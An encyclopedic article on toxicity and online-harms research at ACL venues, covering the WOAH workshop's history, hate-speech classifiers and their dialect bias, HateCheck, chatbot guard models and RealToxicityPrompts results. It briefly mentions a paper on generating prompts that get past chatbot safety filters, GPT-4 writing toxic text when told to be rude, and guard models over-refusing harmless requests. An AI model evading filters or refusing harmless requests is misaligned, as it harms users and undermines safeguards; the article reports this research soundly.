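# Toxicity and online harms research at Association for Computational Linguistics venues

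## Background: the ACL venues, the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms, and the terms used

Toxicity and online harms research is a branch of natural language processing (NLP), the field of computing that deals with human language. It studies text that insults, threatens or demeans people. Researchers began with what people write online, and trained programs to find abusive posts for moderators to deal with. Around 2020 many of them turned to language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, and used similar tools to measure how often a model's output was toxic and to make it less so. Much of this work appeared at the venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), where a workshop on the subject, now the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH), has met every year since 2017.

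### The ACL and its venues

The ACL is an international scientific society founded in 1962. Its Annual Meeting, which researchers call "ACL", is the best-known conference in the field. The Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) has similar standing, and NAACL is the conference of the association's North American chapter. NLP researchers publish mainly at conferences, not in journals. Authors submit full papers, reviewers judge them without knowing who wrote them, and accepted papers appear in proceedings that are free to read in the ACL Anthology, the association's online archive.

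Since 2020 the ACL has also published "Findings", volumes of papers that passed review but did not get a place at the main conference, because there are more good papers than places on the programme. RealToxicityPrompts, the best-known test of how often language models write toxic text, came out in Findings in 2020. Workshops are smaller than the main conferences. Each covers one subject, has its own organisers and reviewers, and usually runs for a single day alongside a main conference. Workshops have room for early or unusual work, and some invite Findings authors to present. The Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms had two Findings papers on its programme in 2020 and four in 2021.

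### From abusive language to online harms

The first Workshop on Abusive Language Online met in Vancouver on 4 August 2017, alongside that year's ACL meeting. Bullying and hate speech had surged in comment sections and on social media, and governments, platforms and individuals were struggling to respond. Waseem, Chun and colleagues (2017) wrote in *The First Workshop on Abusive Language Online* that NLP was "in a unique position to develop automated methods" to find and filter such language. They expected the field to need outside help, so every submission went to three reviewers from NLP and at least one from another discipline. Both invited speakers also came from outside NLP. Carol Todd campaigns on online exploitation in memory of her daughter, and Brianna Wu is a game developer whom hate groups had targeted. The panellists included Lucas Dixon, chief scientist of Jigsaw, a Google unit.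 Earlier that year, Jigsaw had launched the Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity.

The 14 papers of 2017 already covered Arabic, Slovene, Greek and Chinese as well as English, and a few addressed problems other than detection. *Rephrasing Profanity in Chinese Text* (Su et al., 2017) gives 29 rules for replacing swear words with inoffensive ones while keeping the sentence's meaning. Another group studied counterspeech, the practice of replying to abuse to challenge it instead of removing it.

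The second workshop met in Brussels a year later, and Fišer, Huang and colleagues (2018) reported in *Second Workshop on Abusive Language Online* that submissions had more than doubled. The third met in Florence, and Roberts, Tetreault and colleagues (2019) edited its proceedings.

The workshop took its present name at its fourth edition, in 2020. The organisers put the old name in brackets in WOAH's call for papers (2020), but gave no reason for the change there or in the proceedings. That year they also opened a track for reports from civil society groups, ran a session at the human rights conference RightsCon, and chose bias in detection systems as their theme (Akiwowo, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020, *The Fourth Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms*). These changes suggest that they wanted a name that also covered harms other than abusive language, such as moderation tools wrongly silencing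 the people they should protect.

The Anthology has one page for the *Workshop on Abusive Language Online (ALW)* up to 2020 and another for the *Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH)* from 2021. Together they list 213 items for the first nine editions. Most of the yearly counts seem to include the volume's front matter, so the number of papers is a little over 200. The submission and acceptance figures below come from the organisers.

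| Year | Place and host conference | Submitted | Accepted | Items in the Anthology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Vancouver, ACL | 21 | 14 | 15 |
| 2018 | Brussels, EMNLP | 48 | 21 | 21 |
| 2019 | Florence, ACL | – | – | 21 |
| 2020 | Online, EMNLP | 53 | 24 | 23 |
| 2021 | Online, ACL | 48 | 24 | 25 |
| 2022 | Seattle, NAACL | 47 | 24 | 25 |
| 2023 | Toronto, ACL | 55 | 25 | 19 |
| 2024 | Mexico City, NAACL | 56 | 33 | 25 |
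| 2025 | Vienna, ACL | 72 archival, 15 non-archival | 38 archival, 11 non-archival | 39 |

The workshop accepts non-archival papers, which are presented there but not published in its proceedings, so the Anthology lists only 25 items for 2024 although the organisers accepted 33 papers. Allowing for this difference, the workshop grew quickly at the start, stayed near 50 submissions until 2024, and grew again in 2025. The plateau is a poor measure of interest in the subject because researchers were also publishing on it at the main conferences and in Findings.

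From 2020 on, the yearly themes seem to be topics the organisers thought the field was neglecting. *The 5th Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) kept the theme of bias and added the workshop's first official shared task, a contest in which teams work on the same data. The teams had to detect hateful memes, which is hard for software because a harmless picture and a harmless caption can be hateful in combination. The 2022 theme was languages with few resources. Narang, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues (2022), in *The Sixth Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms*, wrote that English dominated the available data, while languages such as Urdu and Amharic had almost none. The 2023 theme was disagreement among annotators, the people who label texts as abusive or not.

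Language models became the workshop's theme in 2024. In *The 8th Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH)*, Röttger, Chung and colleagues (2024) warned that widely available models would readily follow malicious instructions and write toxic text if they lacked safeguards. They also hoped that these models might improve moderation and help people write counterspeech. The workshop's speakers included staff of OpenAI and of NIST, the United States standards institute.

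Calabrese, de Kock and colleagues (2025) chose the theme "Harms Beyond Hate Speech" for *The 9th Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH)*, held in Vienna on 1 August 2025, and asked for work on radicalisation, misinformation and child sexual abuse material. Chatbot safety was by then an ordinary part of the programme. One paper proposed a filter for harmful requests to a model, and another proposed a way to generate prompts that get past such filters. A third, whose title ends "We are Not There Yet", tested whether large models can rank the harmfulness of smaller models' output.

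The organisers set the tenth edition for 29 October 2026, at EMNLP in Budapest, with the theme "Ten Years of WOAH: Reflecting on Progress and New Frontiers". In their call for papers, WOAH (2026), they write that researchers over the past decade often prioritised detection over intervention, well-resourced languages over the rest of the world, and narrowly defined offences over structural harms. They add that researchers paid too little attention to platforms' incentives and to the experience of the people affected, and still have little agreement on what counts as harm.

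The 2025 programme supports much of this criticism. Of the 38 archival papers that Calabrese, de Kock and colleagues accepted, 18 have some form of "detection" or "classification" in the title. Two are about generating counterspeech and one is about rewriting toxic text. The languages and countries in the titles are all European: German, Italian, Lithuanian, Dutch and Swedish, with one study of Greece. The programme also included work on Indonesian, but only in a civil society report and a non-archival paper. The 2024 programme was more varied, with papers on Hausa, Hebrew, Ukrainian and the languages of Singapore, so the criticism about languages fits some years better than others. In August 2026, *Join Us in Organising the 11th Edition of the WOAH Workshop!* (Calabrese, 2026) invited people to help organise the next edition.

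### Abusive language, toxicity and hate speech

"Abusive language", the broadest of the three terms, covers any text that attacks, demeans or threatens a person or a group, including bullying and harassment. "Post here again and your whole school will hear about it" is abusive, even though every word is ordinary.

In most of this research, "toxicity" has the meaning used by the Perspective API, which defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. An example is "What a stupid article, did you even read it before posting?"

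"Hate speech" is a narrower term for language that attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexuality. "People of that religion should not be allowed to teach children" is an example.

The remark about the stupid article attacks no protected group, so it is toxic without being hateful. Many readers would find the remark about teachers toxic although it contains no rude word, and a program that has learned to look for insults could easily miss it. A remark can also contain a swear word without abusing anyone, as in "that was a bloody good match". Grammar alone can express contempt. Palmer and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal is not a Noun*, studied neutral adjectives that become pejorative when used as nouns, as when "gay people" becomes "the gays".

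Toxic comments can also be constructive. *Constructive Language in News Comments* (Kolhatkar and Taboada, 2017) reports on a set of news comments labelled by crowd workers. About 18 per cent of the constructive comments were toxic, compared with 21 per cent of the others, so deleting every toxic comment would have removed nearly a fifth of the constructive ones.

Researchers noticed early that they were using the same label for different tasks. *Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) proposed sorting the work by whether the text targets a particular person or a whole group, and whether the abuse is open or implied. The threat about the school targets one person, while the remark about teachers targets a group. A milder version of that remark ("I would just feel safer with someone else teaching them") would only imply the attack. A program trained on a dataset full of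 open insults to individuals learns little about implied abuse of groups.

The field did not then adopt a shared scheme. In their 2019 call, the organisers of the third Workshop on Abusive Language Online described the research as in its infancy and without an agreed typology. The call for the tenth edition, seven years later, included much the same complaint. Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what is hateful. Chung, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues (2023), in *7th Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH 2023)*, held that there are "diverse valid beliefs" on the question, that these vary with social, cultural and legal norms, and that annotators encode their own beliefs in the data when they label it. If that is right, better instructions to annotators will remove only some of the disagreement, and two studies that report on "toxicity" may have counted different things.

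### Classifiers, language models and the Perspective API

A classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories. Its developers collect examples, have annotators label each one, and adjust the program until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Given a new comment, a typical classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, and someone must choose the threshold above which a text counts as toxic. A comment that scores 0.62 counts as toxic with a threshold of 0.5 but not with a threshold of 0.8.

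A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is an abusive text that it misses. Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives but increases false negatives. When abuse is rare, false positives can make up a large share of the flagged texts. Suppose that 50 comments in 1,000 are abusive, and that a classifier catches 40 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the 950 harmless comments. It will flag about 48 harmless comments and 40 abusive ones, so more than half of the flagged comments a moderator sees will be harmless.

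A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next and adding it to the text so far. It learns to make these predictions from a very large body of writing. The text it starts from is called the prompt, which can be a question to a chatbot or half a sentence for the model to finish. Because the model usually picks at random among likely words, the same prompt can lead to a polite continuation on one attempt and an insulting one on the next, so researchers have to sample many times to measure how toxic a model is. They rarely read all the samples themselves. They use a classifier to judge them, and its mistakes cause errors in the measured toxicity of the model.

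For much of the past decade that classifier was the Perspective API, which Jigsaw launched in 2017 as a free service for publishers and platforms that moderate comments. A website or a researcher's program sends it text and gets back a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and can also request separate scores for attributes such as insults and threats. The toxicity score estimates how likely a reader is to find the text toxic, so a score of 0.9 means that about nine readers in ten would probably find it toxic. It does not measure how severe the toxicity is, and a plain, mild insult can score higher than a veiled and much nastier remark. Jigsaw's staff told the 2022 workshop about a new model that had let them add ten languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Korean, according to the abstract that Narang and colleagues printed. The service closes on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement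 and Transition Period* lists lower demand for a standalone tool among the reasons.

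## Detecting abuse: from hate-speech classifiers to filters for chatbots

To build an abuse detector, researchers sample posts, write guidelines that tell annotators what counts as abuse, and collect labels. They train a classifier on most of the labelled posts, choose a threshold for flagging posts, and test the classifier on the rest. This test is easier than real moderation because the test posts come from the same sample as the training posts and have labels from the same annotators. A classifier can therefore score well even if the sample is unrepresentative or the labels are biased.

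### An early detector and its data

Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, built one of the field's most widely used early datasets, and the ACL (2026) gave their paper a Test-of-Time award. They first searched Twitter by hand for common slurs and terms about minorities. From the results they chose 17 search terms, which they used to collect 136,052 tweets over two months. One term was "MKR", short for the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants attracted sexist remarks.

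The two researchers labelled 16,914 of these tweets using 11 criteria. A tweet counted as offensive if, for example, it contained a racist or sexist slur, negatively stereotyped a minority, or defended xenophobia. An outside reviewer then checked the labels, and agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Most disagreements were about sexism. One tweet told a contestant called Kat that everyone else had fought hard too. The researchers thought it singled out a woman, while the reviewer took it as a comment about effort.

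Their classifier used logistic regression, a simple method that adds up a weight for each feature of a text. With whole words as features, it reached an F1 score of 64.6 out of 100. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that are abusive, with recall, the share of abusive posts that the classifier flags. With fragments of up to four characters as features, the score rose to 73.9, partly because fragments recur more often than whole words.

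The word fragments that the classifier weighted most heavily towards "racist" were pieces of "Islam" and "Muslim". All 1,972 racist tweets came from nine accounts, so the classifier may partly have learned which topics those users wrote about. Such a classifier could easily flag an ordinary discussion of Islam as racist.

Waseem and colleagues noted a year later that some messages in Waseem and Hovy's hate-speech category would have counted as merely offensive under other researchers' guidelines. Their typology separates directed from general abuse and explicit from implicit abuse. Explicit abuse often contains telltale words, so a word list catches much of it. Word lists miss implicit abuse, such as sarcastic praise of someone's intelligence or the use of "skypes" on some forums as a code word for Jews. Annotators find directed abuse easier to judge because they can see who the victim is.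 In one study of cyberbullying, annotators agreed on 93 per cent of cases, while studies of harassment, offensive language and hate speech typically reported kappas between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Rare abuse and false alarms

Posts collected by searching for slurs contain far more abuse than a normal feed. If 100 posts in 10,000 are hateful, a detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will flag 90 hateful posts and 495 harmless ones, so only about 15 per cent of its flags are right. If half the posts were hateful, about 95 per cent of the same detector's flags would be right.

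If *p* is the share of posts that are hateful, *r* is the share of hateful posts that the detector catches (its recall), and *f* is the share of harmless posts that it flags, then its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). To reach a precision of one half in the realistic case, the detector would have to catch 90 per cent of hateful posts while flagging only 0.9 per cent of harmless ones.

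In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested detectors under realistic conditions. From the roughly 375 million tweets posted on 21 September 2022, they drew random samples of 20,000 for each of eight languages and each of four countries where English dominates the platform: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Three annotators labelled each sampled tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, 0.7 per cent were hateful, ranging from 0.2 per cent in Kenya to 1.7 per cent in India.

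The team ran popular public hate-speech models, Perspective's "identity attack" score and two small language models on these samples. They measured average precision, which is roughly a detector's precision averaged over all possible thresholds. The mean was 9.4 per cent on HateDay, compared with 40 per cent on existing academic datasets. Part of this gap arises because average precision falls as hate becomes rarer. Ranking the HateDay tweets at random would score only about 0.7 per cent, so 9.4 per cent is well above chance. But moderators work with the real mix of posts, so the HateDay figure is the relevant one for them.

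Many of the false alarms were offensive tweets that were not hateful, which made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. The detectors also missed a lot of political hate, which accounts for 66 per cent of the German hate in HateDay but is rare in most academic datasets. Detectors did better where the targets in the academic data matched the real ones (a correlation of 0.76), whereas the amount of labelled data made no significant difference. That comparison has only 12 data points, but it suggests that collecting more of the same data will not help much.

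A platform can have moderators check flagged posts before it removes any. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that to catch over 80 per cent of hateful tweets, moderators would have to read at least a tenth of all tweets, or about 5.1 million a day in English. If they read only 1 per cent, they would catch between 20 and 40 per cent of hateful tweets in most of the languages and countries. The estimates come from one day on one platform, and the Kenyan sample contains only 31 hateful tweets. Large platforms' own systems may do better because they have private models and know their users' histories.

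### Dialect and identity

Hate-speech classifiers wrongly flag posts by some groups more often than posts by others. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. They trained classifiers on two popular Twitter datasets and used an existing language model to estimate each tweet's dialect. One classifier wrongly marked 46.3 per cent of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of those in white-aligned English. For the classifier trained on the other dataset, the false-alarm rates for "abusive" were 26.0 and 4.5 per cent.

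The first classifier's overall accuracy was higher on African American English (94.3 per cent, against 87.5 per cent), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. The false-alarm rates may also understate it, because they cover only tweets that annotators had labelled inoffensive, and the annotators made similar mistakes.

Sap and colleagues showed this with an experiment on 1,351 tweets. When asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, annotators given no extra information answered a plain "yes" in 42.5 per cent of cases. The share fell to 33.1 per cent when the instructions named the dialect, and to 30.1 per cent when they asked annotators to consider the author's likely race. Three-quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced. Still, a sentence or two of context changed the labels, which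 would change what a classifier learns from them.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, presented at the 2019 Workshop on Abusive Language Online, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five datasets and ran them on tweets from users whose language was typical of Black or of white Americans. The largest gap came from a dataset that Davidson had helped to build. Its classifier labelled 17.3 per cent of the black-aligned tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5 per cent of the white-aligned ones, and labelled 4.9 and 1.9 per cent respectively as hate speech. The one exception was the classifier trained on the tweets of Waseem and Hovy, which predicted racism slightly more often for white-aligned tweets, although it rarely predicted racism at all.

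Nobody had labelled these test tweets for abuse, so some of the difference could be real. To check, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same keyword. The gap shrank in most cases but did not disappear. Words for identities cause similar errors. Early versions of Perspective gave a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man" because "gay" had appeared so often in abusive training comments.

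Correcting a classifier's biases has proved difficult. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested two approaches. One trains the main classifier alongside a second model that uses only the suspect features, such as swear words, so that the main classifier learns to rely on other evidence. The other removes training examples that look too easy, on the theory that a classifier can get them right with a crude shortcut. Neither removed the dialect bias. One version of the first also cut accuracy from 94.2 to 89.7 per cent and raised the false-alarm rate on neutral mentions of minorities from 10.2 to 14.0 per cent.

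Changing the labels worked better. Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 rewrite tweets labelled toxic from African American English into white-aligned English. If the classifier rated the rewritten version non-toxic, they gave the original the same label. A classifier trained on the new labels had less racial bias. They offer the method only as a proof of concept, and a rewrite could remove a real insult along with the dialect.

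### HateCheck and the errors it separates

Developers cannot see from a single score which kinds of text a detector gets wrong. To show this, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote *HateCheck*, a set of 29 tests with 3,728 short cases in all. They chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 staff at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful text, and 11 contain harmless text that resembles it. The harmless counterpart of "I hate immigrants", for example, is "I love immigrants". Five annotators checked each case, and the team dropped any case where more than one annotator disagreed with the intended label.

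They tested two versions of BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification, after training each on a different Twitter dataset. They also tested Perspective and the commercial moderation tool SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of cases that each detector got right in late 2020 and early 2021.

| Test | Correct label | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
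|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with a slur | hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slur | not hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Harmless swearing | not hateful | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Hate through negation | hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Negated hate | not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

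A reclaimed slur is one that members of the insulted group use among themselves. Negated hate includes sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die", which Perspective almost always flagged. It also flagged most counter-speech, so a platform that relied on it could have silenced people for objecting to abuse. SiftNinja's better scores on these tests mean little, because it let nearly everything through and recognised only 9 per cent of hateful cases. The results for swearing are more encouraging, because the two BERT models and Perspective let harmless swearing pass but still caught most hateful cases that contained swear words.

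One of the BERT models also protected women less than the other six groups. It correctly classified only 34.9 per cent of the template cases about women, compared with about 70 per cent for each of the other groups, although the sentences were otherwise identical.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) applies the same design to ten languages, with 25 tests for Mandarin and 27 for each of the others. It leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent. When Tonneau and colleagues ran their detectors on the HateCheck tests, average precision was 87.2 per cent, more than nine times the HateDay figure. Some of the difference is again due to the share of hateful cases, which is about 69 per cent in the original HateCheck, so even a random ranking would score about 69 per cent.

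HateCheck and HateDay also define hate speech differently. HateCheck covers only legally protected characteristics, so it treats "Death to all capitalists" as non-hateful, while the HateDay annotators labelled "Greens are vermin" as hateful. HateCheck is useful for finding faults, but Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a particular weakness is absent.

### Disagreement among annotators

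HateCheck deliberately leaves out contested cases, which moderators still have to judge. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied who finds what offensive. In one study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. In another, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post.

In the first study, people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57). Conservatives also rated these posts as less racist. In the second study, conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive than liberals did, though this effect was smaller. The annotators' own race made no significant difference to how offensive they found the dialect, so recruiting more Black annotators might not by itself remove the bias. Sap and colleagues also found that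 Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts followed the ratings of people with more racist beliefs somewhat more closely than those of people with less racist beliefs, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Whether disagreement between annotators is a fault depends on what the labels are for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two aims. A platform that wants to enforce its rules needs prescriptive annotation, in which all annotators apply one definition. A researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful should use descriptive annotation, which collects annotators' own opinions. Many dataset creators do neither properly, because they give annotators a vague definition and then take a majority vote.

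To compare the two approaches, the team gave 200 tweets to three groups of 20 annotators. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20 among annotators who gave their personal opinion and 0.78 among those who followed detailed guidelines. The third group, which got only a short definition of hate speech, reached 0.15. Good instructions can therefore remove most disagreement, but a short definition is not enough. High agreement also does not make a definition fair, because annotators whose guidelines ignore dialect will agree on the same mistakes.

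Other researchers train classifiers on the disagreement among annotators. Some classifiers predict each annotator's label separately, while others learn what share of people found a post hateful, such as 60 per cent, instead of a single yes or no. A method called jury learning predicts how a chosen mix of people would vote. Röttger and colleagues report that models that predict annotators' labels separately have matched or beaten ordinary ones even at predicting the majority label. Getting suitable data is harder, because a representative picture of opinion on a single post takes dozens or hundreds of annotators and most datasets have only a few for each post. Researchers often can't tell an unusual belief from a careless click. Someone must also still decide whether 60 per cent is enough to delete a post.

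### From social media to chatbots

Developers now use similar classifiers to check what users send to chatbots and what the chatbots answer. These texts differ from social media posts. For example, a user may politely ask for a cruel joke about a colleague in a request that contains no insult. In *ToxicChat* (Findings of EMNLP 2023), Lin and colleagues collected real messages to an open-source chatbot and found that detectors trained on social media and similar data did poorly on them.

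The categories have widened too. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service with 13 fixed categories, including hate, harassment, self-harm and violence. Meta's Llama Guard, introduced in December 2023, is a language model trained to label both users' messages and chatbots' answers. Meta's researchers reported its results on ToxicChat, a clear case of a company using a dataset from an ACL venue. Llama Guard's instructions include the list of forbidden content, which a developer can edit without training a new model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, goes further, reading a policy the developer has written and reasoning about it before giving a verdict.

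Putting the definition of harm in a prompt makes it visible and easy to change, which older detectors did not allow. A newspaper and a support forum for abuse survivors can use the same model with different rules. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, see this as an improvement but point out that it lets whoever writes the prompt choose the definition. Developers rarely keep careful records of their prompts, so other people may not be able to repeat a result. OpenAI's service has a similar weakness because the company can replace the model without changing its name.

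Some old errors have carried over. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and Hartmann and colleagues report that, according to its documentation, it scores swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Chatbot filters can also produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. If 1 message in 1,000 breaks the rules and a guard model wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, at least nine in ten of its flags will be false alarms, and each may block an innocent user. XSTest checks chatbots for the related fault of refusing harmless questions.

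A general language model can also detect hate speech if it is asked whether a text is hateful. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, conclude that such models work well on unfamiliar kinds of text, but that their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right and their judgements fit some cultures worse than others.

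Tonneau and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 and Aya 23 had average precision of 4.6 and 3.5 per cent on the English tweets in HateDay, compared with 10.1 per cent for Perspective. The two language models were 8-billion-parameter versions from 2024, and the team tried only one prompt. Today's best models are far more capable and probably do better, but how much better is uncertain. HateCheck alone could not establish this, because its test cases have been public for years and may be in the models' training data. A fresh random sample of posts would be a fairer test.

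## Measuring toxic output: RealToxicityPrompts and the Perspective API

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used the Perspective API to measure what they called toxic degeneration, in which a model produces toxic text, even from a harmless prompt. Companies and universities later used the test on their own models. Those studies usually counted an output as toxic if Perspective scored it at 0.5 or above.

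### How the test works

Gehman and colleagues took sentences from OpenWebText, a public collection of about 8 million English web pages linked from Reddit. A random sample would have contained few toxic sentences, so they scored sentences with Perspective and picked 25,000 from each quarter of its scale, 100,000 in all. They cut each sentence in half and scored the halves separately, with the first half serving as a prompt for a language model to continue. About 22,000 prompts scored 0.5 or more and count as toxic, and the other 77,000 count as non-toxic.

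At least a third of the non-toxic prompts must be openings of toxic sentences, because half of the 100,000 sentences were toxic as a whole, but usually only one half of a sentence contained the toxicity. A model's score on the non-toxic prompts therefore probably overstates how often everyday text would lead it to produce toxic output.

For each prompt, the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Perspective scores each one. There are two measures:

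- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

Both RealToxicityPrompts measures depend on the most toxic of 25 continuations of each prompt, which can be very different from a model's typical output. If 24 continuations score 0.1 and one scores 0.7, the prompt counts as 0.7 in the average of maximum scores and as toxic in the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

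### Results for the first five models

Gehman and colleagues tested base models released between 2018 and 2020. CTRL appears twice, once set to imitate general web pages and once set to imitate Wikipedia, because users can choose the kind of text it imitates. The GPT-3 results are for the model without OpenAI's content filter, as the Allen Institute for AI notes on the project's website.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
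|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| CTRL (web) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| CTRL (Wikipedia) | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

GPT-3 was more than a thousand times larger than the version of GPT-2 tested, yet the two had almost the same toxicity scores. OpenAI had trained both on similar web text.

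The 0.48 for GPT-2 does not mean that half of its output was toxic. It means that 48 per cent of the non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. Suppose that every continuation had the same chance *q* of being toxic. The chance that all 25 are harmless is then (1 − *q*)^25, so:

1 − (1 − *q*)^25 = 0.48

*q* = 1 − 0.52^(1/25) ≈ 0.026

On this assumption, only about 2.6 per cent of continuations were toxic. But some prompts are riskier than others, and 2.6 per cent is the lowest average that fits the result. At the other extreme, the result could also be 0.48 if 48 per cent of the prompts produced toxic text every time and the rest never did.

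A direct count points to the low end of this range. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) had GPT-2 write one continuation for each prompt in a subset of the dataset, and about 4.2 per cent of the continuations of non-toxic prompts were toxic. They used a later version of Perspective, so the 2020 figure could have been somewhat different.

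### Toxic text in the training data

The five models could also write toxic text without any prompt. Each produced at least one output scoring above 0.5 within about 100 attempts, and most produced one above 0.9 within 1,000. To find the source of this toxicity, Gehman and colleagues scored two large collections of web text. They found that 2.1 per cent of documents were toxic in OpenWebText and 4.3 per cent in OpenAI's WebText, the training data of GPT-2, although OpenAI had blocked pages from some offensive Reddit communities.

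At least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents had been linked on r/The_Donald, which Reddit had quarantined, and another 4,000 on the banned r/WhiteRights. These are minimum figures because the team could trace only part of the data.

The comparison between models gives some support to the idea that toxicity comes from training data. GPT-1, which was trained on a collection of books with a lot of toxic text, had the worst scores. CTRL was much less toxic when it imitated Wikipedia without a prompt, but this advantage nearly disappeared when it had a prompt to continue, so the text a user supplies also matters.

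### Use in model reports

Developers of large models soon adopted the test, though often with changes. *OPT* (2022), from Meta, followed Google's set-up for its PaLM model, with 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts, and reported average toxicity instead of the worst case. OPT was more toxic than PaLM or GPT-3, and Meta's researchers suspected that unmoderated social media posts in OPT's training data were the reason. *GLM-130B* (2022), from a Chinese team, scored only the first sentence of each continuation because Perspective's scores seemed to rise with the length of a text. If so, a model could look more toxic simply because it wrote more.

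*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced HELM, a Stanford benchmark that compares many models on the same tasks, including RealToxicityPrompts. HELM uses five continuations per prompt, and Stanford AIMS's *RealToxicityPrompts* page warns that HELM's figures are not comparable with the original ones. For example, a model with a 2.6 per cent chance of producing toxic text on each attempt would have a toxicity probability of 48 per cent over 25 attempts but only 12 per cent over five.

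Chat models were far less toxic than base models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73 per cent of the time on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 6.48 per cent for GPT-3.5. These figures appear to be shares of all outputs, so they also cannot be compared with the 2020 results.

*DecodingTrust* (2023) applied the original measures to two sets of about 1,200 prompts. One was a random sample of non-toxic prompts. The other, the "challenging" set, contained prompts that had led all five of the 2020 models to write text scoring 0.9 or more. On the non-toxic prompts, toxicity probability was 0.3 per cent for GPT-4 and 31 per cent for GPT-3. On the challenging prompts, it was 31 per cent for GPT-4 and 100 per cent for GPT-3. But when the researchers told GPT-4 to prefer rude and disrespectful language, it produced toxic text for practically every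 prompt, including the non-toxic ones.

More recent open models have the same gap. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, report that, on non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability was 20.3 per cent for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 2.6 per cent for the version trained to follow instructions. They define the measure loosely, so the difference between the two versions is more informative than either number.

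Some model reports still include the test in 2026. *Apertus* (2025), on a family of open Swiss models, described it as one of the most widely used of its kind, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports new results. The Apertus team uses a random subset of the prompts and scores the output with the guard model Llama Guard 3 instead of Perspective. On this version, seven open chat models produced toxic text between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent of the time. These figures do not show whether the models are politer than GPT-4 was, because Llama Guard checks for breaches of a safety policy and may not flag rude remarks that Perspective would.

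Reports on many of the best-known models no longer include a separate toxicity result. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers tested and marks toxicity as missing for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3, among others. The list has at least one error, because it also marks toxicity as missing for GPT-4.

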